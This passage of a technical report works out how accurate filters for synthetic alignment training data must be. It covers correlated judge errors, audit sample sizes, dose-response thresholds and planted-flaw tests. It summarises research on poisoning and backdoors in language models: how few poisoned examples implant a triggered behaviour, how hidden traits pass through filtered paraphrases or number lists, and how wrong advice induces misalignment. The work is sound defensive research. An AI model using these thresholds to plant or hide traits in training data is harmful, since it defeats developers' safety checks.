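where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these ten, the result is about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The judges were choosing the better of two answers, so the figures for a harm filter may differ.

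If two filters have the same miss rate m, the share of flawed examples that both miss is m² + ρ × m(1 − m), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 10% and ρ at 0.56, this share is 6%, compared with 1% if the misses were uncorrelated. The table applies these rates to 10,000 examples, 10% of them flawed, with a 5% false-positive rate for each filter. It assumes that false positives are as strongly correlated as misses.

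| Filtering rule | Flawed examples left | Residual share |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 100 | 1.2% |
| Remove if either filter flags, independent errors | 10 | 0.12% |
| Remove if either filter flags, correlation 0.56 | 60 | 0.72% |
| Remove only if both filters flag, independent errors | 190 | 2.1% |

Removing an example only when both filters flag it increases the number of misses, because a flawed example stays if either filter misses it. Developers use this rule to protect clean data and save computing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to remove text related to biological weapons. They applied a keyword list first, and 91.58% of documents passed it without further review. In one version of the pipeline, a classifier then checked the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restored some of them. This version removed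 4.96% of the documents in that part, compared with 9.36% for the keyword list alone. No second-stage classifier could have caught a harmful document that avoided the keywords.

Combining judges of different kinds may help, but the evidence is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open models, and their mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. But on one benchmark, the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combined language models with a different type of judge and also found correlated errors, so running one after the other gained little.

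### Checking a random sample

The developer can estimate what the filters left by drawing n surviving examples at random and having people check them. If the residual share is q, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest share that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q, so the bound is

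q ≈ 3/n

The bound rises to about 4.7/n if the audit finds one flawed example and to about 6.3/n if it finds two. The table shows which flaw rates an audit rules out when it finds none.

| Survivors checked, none flawed | Highest plausible share | Flawed examples possible in 10,000 | In 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 9,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 300 |

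An audit of a given size limits the share of flawed examples equally well in any dataset, but it limits their number less tightly in a larger one. To rule out more than 100 flawed examples, a developer has to check about 300 examples if 10,000 passed the filter, but 9,000 if 300,000 passed.

A random sample can also miss flaws that are concentrated in one place. The earlier section on number and share described a hypothetical cue, a rare label on 300 examples, 250 of which had bad answers. In a dataset of 100,000, a random audit of 300 examples would find none of those bad answers 47% of the time. Checking ten examples with that label would almost certainly reveal the problem. Developers should therefore draw part of the sample from each template, topic and generator.

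Auditing both the removed examples and the survivors gives an estimate of recall. In the example with 10,000 drafts, the filter removes 1,350, and an audit would find that about two thirds of them, or 900, were flawed. If 1.2% of the survivors are flawed, about 100 flawed examples remain, and recall is 90%. But an audit of 300 survivors would find three or four flawed examples on average. It could easily find one, which would put the estimate at 97%, or seven, which would put it at 82%.

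### When the auditor also makes mistakes

An auditor, whether a person or a model, misses some flaws and raises some false alarms. If it catches a share s of flawed examples and wrongly flags a share a of clean ones, the share it flags is

x = s × q + a × (1 − q)

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

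q = (x − a) / (s − a)

The judge in *SARSteer* flagged 226 of 500 answers, or 45.2%. It flagged 98.4% of the answers that people marked unsafe (s) and 13.7% of the rest (a), so the correction gives an unsafe rate of 37.2%. This matches the share that people marked unsafe (186 of 500), as it must, because s and a were measured on the same 500 answers.

The correction works much less well when flaws are rare. If 1% of survivors were flawed, the same judge would flag 14.5% of all survivors, nearly all by mistake. With a sample of 300, the corrected estimate would typically be off by 2.4 points by chance, so a true share of 1% could come out as 3% or as less than zero. A larger sample wouldn't solve this, because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 314 safe answers and is typically off by about two points.

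Developers can remove the auditor's false alarms by having people review everything it flags, if those people judge correctly. That leaves only the auditor's misses. If reviewers confirm no flaws in a sample of n examples that passed the filter, the upper bound on the residual share of flawed examples becomes 3/(n × s), where s is the share of flaws the auditor catches. An auditor that catches half of the flaws needs twice as large a sample as one that catches them all to reach the same bound. If s is 1.2%, the share GPT-4o flagged in the false-fact data, 300 clean results would only show that the residual share is below about 83%.

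The value of s must be measured on flaws that survived the filter, because they are harder to catch than typical ones. In the invented example with blatant and subtle flaws, 93% of the flawed examples that pass the first filter are subtle. A second judge that catches 89% of the flawed examples in the original data would catch only 54% of those that passed the filter. An audit by the filter's own judge is even less informative, since that judge has already passed every surviving example.

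People are better auditors but still disagree. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers, and 108 were still ambiguous or only partly compliant after they had settled their differences. GPT-4o agreed with the final label on 103 of the other 132. The sample deliberately included many answers that automatic judges had disagreed about, so ordinary data should be easier to label. Still, auditors need a rule for borderline cases before they start, or the residual share will depend on who checks.

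### Weakening a filter on purpose

Researchers can test how much a filter's errors matter by adding more of them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop small models from learning medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the pretraining text, and training skipped them. With the best version of this method, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with one seven-thousandth of the computing.

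Rathi and Radford reversed the classifier's labels at random at increasing rates and trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters. The first small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective, and further increases mattered less. The same pattern appeared when harmful examples weakened refusals, and when Dymkiewicz and colleagues mixed flawed answers with clean ones in stratified inoculation. Rathi and Radford couldn't test error rates near zero, because their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens.

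A weak classifier could still make a good filter if its threshold was set for very high recall. This also removed much harmless text, but larger models learned enough about other subjects from what was left, although general performance was somewhat worse. Aggressive filtering may do less harm to alignment data, since a few thousand examples are enough to teach a manner of answering.

These results apply only loosely to alignment data. The filter removed knowledge, which a model may pick up from scattered fragments, whereas a flawed answer teaches behaviour that clean answers can contradict. The added errors were also random, and a real judge's errors may not be.

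### A "0%" dataset that was clean only by its own labeller

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) studied the limits of filtering in image-generation models. LlavaGuard, a safety classifier, marked 96,000 of 7.94 million training images (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers trained the same model on data with different shares of such images, then requested 10,000 images from each version, using prompts designed to produce unsafe content for 90% of them.

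| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

With ordinary prompts, the rate was about 1% in every version. Unsafe output again rose most steeply at the lowest doses, but most of it remained even when LlavaGuard flagged nothing in the data as unsafe.

The "0%" dataset was clean only according to LlavaGuard. At least two of three other classifiers rated 1.0% of its images unsafe, which is about 78,000 images, nearly as many as LlavaGuard had removed. The researchers then built a stricter dataset of images that all four classifiers accepted, but this lowered the rate of unsafe output only to 13.6%. They conclude that mislabelled images can't explain the rest, and that the model probably combines safe elements into unsafe images. All four classifiers could have missed the same unsafe images, but they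 would have to have missed very many to account for a rate that high. Even a perfect filter would therefore have left most of the unsafe output, as with the models that refused less after fine-tuning on harmless data.

This study also bears on whether the number or the share of flawed examples matters. With 1.2% unsafe images, models trained on 1 million and 8 million images produced unsafe output at similar rates (21.5% and 20.6%). Putting all 96,000 unsafe images from the larger dataset into a dataset of 1 million raised the rate to 26.2%. For this flaw, which has no trigger, the rate of unsafe output therefore depended on the share of unsafe images rather than their number. All models trained for the same number of steps, so each unsafe image was repeated more often with the smaller dataset, but doubling the training at a fixed share barely changed the result.

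### Screening by internal activity

Some filters measure how a model responds internally to a training example instead of judging the example's text. One method uses persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. *Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models* (2025) proposes running training data through the model before fine-tuning and flagging datasets that push its activity towards a bad trait.

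Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this on their false-fact data, almost all of which had passed the harm filters. The vectors did detect the falsehood, since the false datasets scored higher than matched true versions for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the scores didn't show which false datasets would do more damage. For 11 of the 12 facts, data from a generator told to assert the false fact caused more misalignment than data from a generator given a coherent story in which the fact was true, yet the two sets had similar scores on every trait. The test also relied on a true version of each dataset for comparison, which developers usually don't have.

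To find apparently harmless examples that weaken a model's refusals, *DataShield* (2026) scores each example by how strongly it pushes the model towards compliance. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector from a model's internal layers that recognised harmful text better than the leading open safety classifiers. They tested it on prompts and answers, so its value for screening training data is unproven.

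Filters have the most trouble catching a trait that passes from one model to another through unrelated text, like the preference for German that Clarke and colleagues transmitted through lists of numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had a model with a favourite animal paraphrase ordinary text, then checked the paraphrases with a strict filter for faithfulness and a second judge. A model trained on the filtered paraphrases still named dolphins as its favourite about 19 percentage points more often. Most of the evidence for this kind of transfer comes from cases where both models started out the same.

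Gradient-based attribution only sometimes caught data that carried hidden traits. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested it on number lists from models with a preference for a particular animal. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the highest-scoring lists worked well against a preference for dogs and less well against one for elephants. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, removing whole lists had almost no effect except for dogs. Masking individual tokens worked better than removing whole lists, but the researchers couldn't explain why results varied so much between settings. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote each example and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

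## What error rate a filter has to reach

How many flawed examples a filter may leave in the data depends on the kind of flaw and, for some kinds, on the size of the dataset. Suppose a developer generates 100,000 examples, 5% of them flawed, and filters them with a judge that wrongly removes 2% of the clean ones. The judge keeps 93,100 clean examples, and its recall determines how many of the 5,000 flawed ones remain. The table gives results for this dataset and for one of 10 million examples, 500,000 of them flawed.

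| Recall | Flawed left from 100,000 | Flawed left from 10 million | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 50,000 | 0.53% |
| 95% | 250 | 25,000 | 0.27% |
| 99% | 50 | 5,000 | 0.05% |
| 99.95% | 2 or 3 | 250 | 0.003% |

The dose-response experiments suggest a different limit for each kind of flaw. The next table gives the recall a filter would need to meet each limit if every flawed example were of that kind. The limits are estimates that no experiment has tested directly. They include a safety margin, whose size is a matter of judgement.

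| Kind of flaw | Limit after filtering | Recall for 100,000 | Recall for 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly reversed preference labels | 10% of pairs | no filter needed | no filter needed |
| Consistently wrong advice | 0.5% of the examples on a subject | 91% | 91% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 50 examples | 99% | 99.99% |
| Flaws that may share a cue | 250 examples | 95% | 99.95% |

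### Random errors

Filtering out random labelling errors helps about as much as generating a little more data. By the inverse-square rule for label noise, 100,000 preference pairs with 5% of their labels reversed are worth about 81,000 correct pairs. A filter with 90% recall leaves 93,600 pairs, which are worth about 91,600 correct ones. Raising its recall to 99% increases the equivalent number of correct pairs to about 93,000, a gain of 1.5%.

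In theory, most of the signal survives even 20% label noise, but in one experiment that much noise erased almost half of a model's gains from preference training. A limit of 10% leaves a margin for losses larger than the theory predicts. If 35% of the labels were wrong at the start, the filter would have to remove about 80% of the wrong ones to meet that limit.

This generous limit applies only to random errors. When 10% of the labels wrongly favoured shorter answers, the trained model did barely better than guessing. Before relaxing a filter, a developer should check whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern.

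### Wrong advice

The limit must be much lower for consistently wrong advice. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions only when at least 25% of its training data was wrong, but less visible changes appeared at 5%. At that share, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was more active, and *Conditional misalignment* found misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the flawed data. These changes may begin below 5%. A limit of 0.5% leaves a tenfold margin, and a filter with 91% recall meets it if the wrong answers are spread evenly.

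If the wrong answers are concentrated in one subject, the same filter can leave a much larger share of wrong answers in that subject. Suppose all 5,000 wrong answers are about medicine, and the dataset contains only 5,000 correct medical answers. A recall of 90% leaves 500 wrong answers and 4,900 correct ones, so 9.3% of the remaining medical answers are wrong, although the share in the whole dataset is still 0.53%. Even with 99% recall, 1% of the remaining medical answers are wrong. The developer therefore has to measure the share separately for each subject.

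It's also unclear whether the share of wrong answers matters more than their number. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 5% meant 300 wrong answers out of 6,000. If the number matters more, the 500 left by a filter with 90% recall are too many. A recall of 95% would leave 250, only 50 fewer than in the experiment.

### Harmful answers and cues

The limit on answers that comply with harmful requests has to be a count. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, 100 such answers in a large set of database queries removed much of the resistance to harmful requests in three of five models. The limit of 50 is only half that number, so it isn't especially strict. But alignment data can probably tolerate more, because it contains many good answers to difficult requests.

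The limit of 250 comes from pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a triggered behaviour and 100 were not. This limit is cautious for accidental flaws, which are rarely as uniform as deliberate poison.

But 250 isn't an established limit. In fine-tuning, 50 to 90 uniform examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo to learn a triggered behaviour, while another model barely learned to run an unwanted command from 2,500 poisoned documents. Rathi and Radford suggest that very capable models could learn dangerous skills from the few samples a filter misses.

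The figure therefore makes more sense as a limit on all the remaining flawed examples than on those that share a cue. If a third of the 250 had the same label, as a third of Lowet and Kurzeja's system prompts did, that would be about 83 examples, which is within the range that was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Whether they would do any damage depends on how many good answers have the same label.

### Confirming that a filter meets its target

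A developer can check the limit of 250 flaws by having people read a random sample of the examples that passed the filter. By the 3/n rule, a sample with no flaws must contain about 1,120 examples to rule out more than 250 flaws in the smaller dataset, and about 112,000 to do so in the larger one. Reading the larger sample at one minute per example would take one person roughly a year of full-time work.

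A filter that only just meets the limit will almost always fail this audit. If exactly 250 flawed examples remain in the smaller dataset, the sample will contain three of them on average and none only 5% of the time. If only 50 remain, the sample will be clean 55% of the time. A larger sample that allows for a few flaws is more practical. With about 2,350 checks, the developer can find up to two flawed examples and still rule out more than 250 in total. A filter with 99% recall would pass this larger audit about 87% of the time.

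Planting known flaws in the data before filtering takes less work, because nobody has to read the examples that pass. If the filter catches all n planted flaws, its miss rate is probably below 3/n. Showing a recall of at least 95% therefore takes 60 planted flaws, and showing 99.95% takes 6,000.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a planted-flaw test at the chip company NVIDIA, for a filter that finds benchmark questions that have leaked into training data. The researchers disguised known questions using a different model from the filter's judge, so that the judge couldn't recognise its own rewrites. The filter found 97% and 93% of the paraphrased questions from two benchmarks, but only 74% and 65% when a model had rewritten the questions more abstractly. A planted-flaw test is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter catches flaws that are harder to recognise than the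 planted ones.

### Finding the limit for one's own data

Error limits borrowed from other work were measured on different models, data and flaws, so a developer with enough computing power should measure its own dose-response curve. The best flawed examples to plant are real ones from the same pipeline. Drafts that the judge narrowly rejected are probably the most similar to those it wrongly accepted. The rest of the data should come from the part of the dataset that the developer trusts most, because any hidden flaws there add to the planted ones.

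The developer then plants different numbers of flawed examples in datasets of at least two sizes, such as 0, 100, 300 and 1,000 in datasets of 10,000 and 100,000 examples. If misbehaviour begins at 300 in both datasets, the threshold depends on the number of flawed examples. If it begins at 100 in the smaller dataset and 1,000 in the larger one, the threshold depends on their share, and the limit is around 1%. The clean data has to be the kind of alignment data the developer will use, since unrelated text may not dilute the flaws.

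Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, used a similar procedure. They planted misbehaviour such as flattery in two real fine-tuning datasets, at shares of 10%, 25% and 50%. With one dataset, misbehaviour increased only slightly as the share of flattery rose, which suggests that the most informative shares to test are below 10%. But each dataset had only 1,000 examples, so the results can't separate the effect of the number of flawed examples from the effect of their share.

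Each training run should use the settings planned for the real model, because a lower learning rate can raise the threshold several times over. Results can also differ between runs with the same settings, especially near the threshold. With 1,000 training examples, Souly and colleagues ran each condition twice, and a third time at 30 to 60 poisoned examples, where results varied more.

The tests should include ordinary questions as well as prompts that resemble the planted flaws, for instance with the same template or subject. Souly and colleagues also tried phrases similar to the trigger, to see how precisely the model had learned it. The developer should look at more than one question, because a single question can give a misleading curve, as one did in *Conditional misalignment*.

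Training on harmless data also changes a model's behaviour, so the developer needs a rule for what counts as an effect. Chen, Lee and colleagues gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per type of misbehaviour and had it answer each one 20 times. They counted a change only if it was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless data caused in the same model. Significance alone was too lenient, because with this many answers a shift of about half a percentage point could be significant.

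A fitted curve can help to find the threshold between the tested doses, but the developer should compare it with the actual results. For the experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to German, Souly and colleagues give the formula

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, 32 to 37 poisoned examples are enough for a success rate of 80%, depending on the size of the dataset. In the actual runs, it took between 50 and 90. The published constant may simply be rounded too far, since 0.94 in place of 0.9 gives 54 to 63. A developer who had relied on the formula would have set the limit too low, which is harmless, but rounding in the other direction would have set it too high.

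The last step is to add a safety margin. Suppose the developer finds a threshold of 300 flawed examples at both dataset sizes and divides it by three. The filter may then leave 100 flawed examples, which requires 98% recall for a dataset of 100,000 and 99.98% for one of 10 million. If the threshold is instead 1% of the examples, the same margin lowers it to 0.33%, and 94% recall is enough at any dataset size.

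The right size for the margin is uncertain. *Pick Your Poison* found that the damage depends heavily on which examples carry the flaw, so even a factor of three may be too small if the planted examples happen to do little damage. However, planted flaws that all come from one template will usually do more damage than the same number of scattered ones.

Forecasting can reduce the number of training runs. Chen, Lee and colleagues had a model rate how strongly and how broadly each dataset encouraged misbehaviour, then combined the rating with data from earlier runs. When given one case in which misbehaviour increased and one in which it didn't, the method rated the first as riskier 80% of the time. Leading models that predicted directly were right 48% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method could help a developer choose which flaws to test, but it isn't accurate enough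 to set a limit.

### What filters achieve in practice

Developers don't seem to have published any target error rate for filtering alignment data, though some may have internal ones. The closest thing is the experiment by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who mixed correct and incorrect answers to estimate how much of a dataset must be correct. The error rates researchers have measured for filters on other kinds of synthetic data are often far from the targets above.

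*DKL* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to filter question-and-answer pairs about two books. It removed about 71% of the pairs that people had found badly formed, while discarding 26% of all the pairs for one book and 32% for the other.

In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues planted four kinds of flaw in about 20% of their synthetic data. They ran two filters, one that compared each answer with its source text and one that scored its general quality. The filters caught 82–90% of the answers that contradicted the source or belonged to another field, when the data came from the two larger generators. They caught only 24–42% of the examples with poor instruction quality, a difference that an average over all four kinds would have hidden.

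Published recall figures can also be misleading. *RARE* (2026), which presents a benchmark for document search, reports that two filters had a recall of 89.6% and 83.6% according to human reviewers. But the reviewers checked equal numbers of accepted and rejected items. For the filter with 89.6% recall, 69 of the 120 rejected items and 8 of the 120 accepted items were flawed. Its recall would be about 90% if it rejected half of all items, but about 49% if it rejected only 10%, because the accepted items would then contain more flawed ones in total than the rejected items.

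Agreement between two judges doesn't measure recall either. *From Procedures to Permissions* compared the judge that filtered its data, GLM-5.2, with GPT-6 Sol on 100 examples, and the two agreed on 91%. If these examples were typical of the dataset, GLM-5.2 rejected about 35 and accepted about 65. The nine disagreements could all be flawed examples that GLM-5.2 missed, which would mean that its recall was about 80% and about 14% of the accepted examples were flawed. They could also all be good examples that it rejected. Either way, the comparison can't reveal flaws that both judges missed.

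None of these filters came close to 99.95% recall. With 100,000 examples, the 95% recall target is plausible for obvious flaws, but a developer with 10 million examples can't expect any such filter to leave only 250 flawed ones.

### When other measures do more than a stricter filter

A stricter filter removes more clean data, some of which would have been useful. *PADMÉ* (2026) generated pairs of AI agents' work for testing automated evaluators, and people agreed with the labels of 14 of the 36 pairs that one filter had rejected. Losing clean examples matters little if the developer can easily generate more. It matters more if the filter tends to reject difficult cases, such as a good answer that discusses a harmful option before declining it, because those cases are the most important for training the model.

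Chen, Lee and colleagues found a sign that removing data can itself increase misalignment. They took 1,000 ordinary conversations that had already passed a content filter and trained four models on different versions of them. On three of the models, removing half of the conversations at random led to more misalignment than the other three options, including no filtering. The result is hard to explain and may not apply to larger datasets.

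In the example with 100,000 drafts, if the generator produced 1% flawed drafts instead of 5%, the recall needed to leave 250 flawed drafts would fall from 95% to 75%. With 10 million drafts, it would fall only from 99.95% to 99.75%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the choice among three generators affected the trained model much more than filtering did. Filtering raised the overlap with reference answers by 0.016 points for the smallest generator and by 0.003 for the other two. Switching from the smallest generator without filtering to the largest with it raised the overlap by 0.053. The researchers measured how well the model answered questions about documents, not its values, so the result may not hold for alignment data.

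A developer can also repair rejected drafts instead of discarding them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model diagnose what was wrong with each draft before rewriting it. With the largest generator, 88.5% of the examples eventually passed, compared with 72.2% when the generator simply tried again up to five times. Repair also stopped 89% of the planted flaws, compared with 49% for retries.

Retrying a prompt after the judge rejects a draft gives bad answers more chances to pass. Suppose a prompt always produces a bad answer and the judge catches 90% of bad answers. With up to six attempts and independent errors, the chance that the judge catches every one is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Nearly half of such prompts would therefore add a bad answer to the training data, despite the judge's 90% recall. A developer who uses retries should measure recall on the final dataset, or give up on a prompt after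 one or two failures.

For flaws tied to a cue, standardising the templates and system prompts may be more practical than raising the filter's recall from 99% to 99.95%. This doesn't help when the cue is the subject itself, as with the poisonous fish recipes, and the developer then needs good examples on the same subject.

Good data can also make strict filtering unnecessary, at least in pretraining. After adding documents about well-behaved AIs, Tice and colleagues judged that filtering out discussions of AI wasn't worth the complexity or the risk of losing useful text. They weren't filtering out an assistant's bad answers, though.

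The developer still has to check the trained model, because every estimate of recall depends on flaws that someone thought to look for. Domingues and colleagues recommend measuring several behaviours separately and comparing the results with those of a model trained on harmless data, since two models with the same overall rate may misbehave in entirely different ways. Long conversations also need testing. Chen, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, Anthropic's tool in which an AI auditor questions a model over many turns. After the model was trained on data filtered with the help of forecasts, its worrying behaviour decreased only in the longest audits, of 30 turns, and the decrease was small enough to be due to chance.
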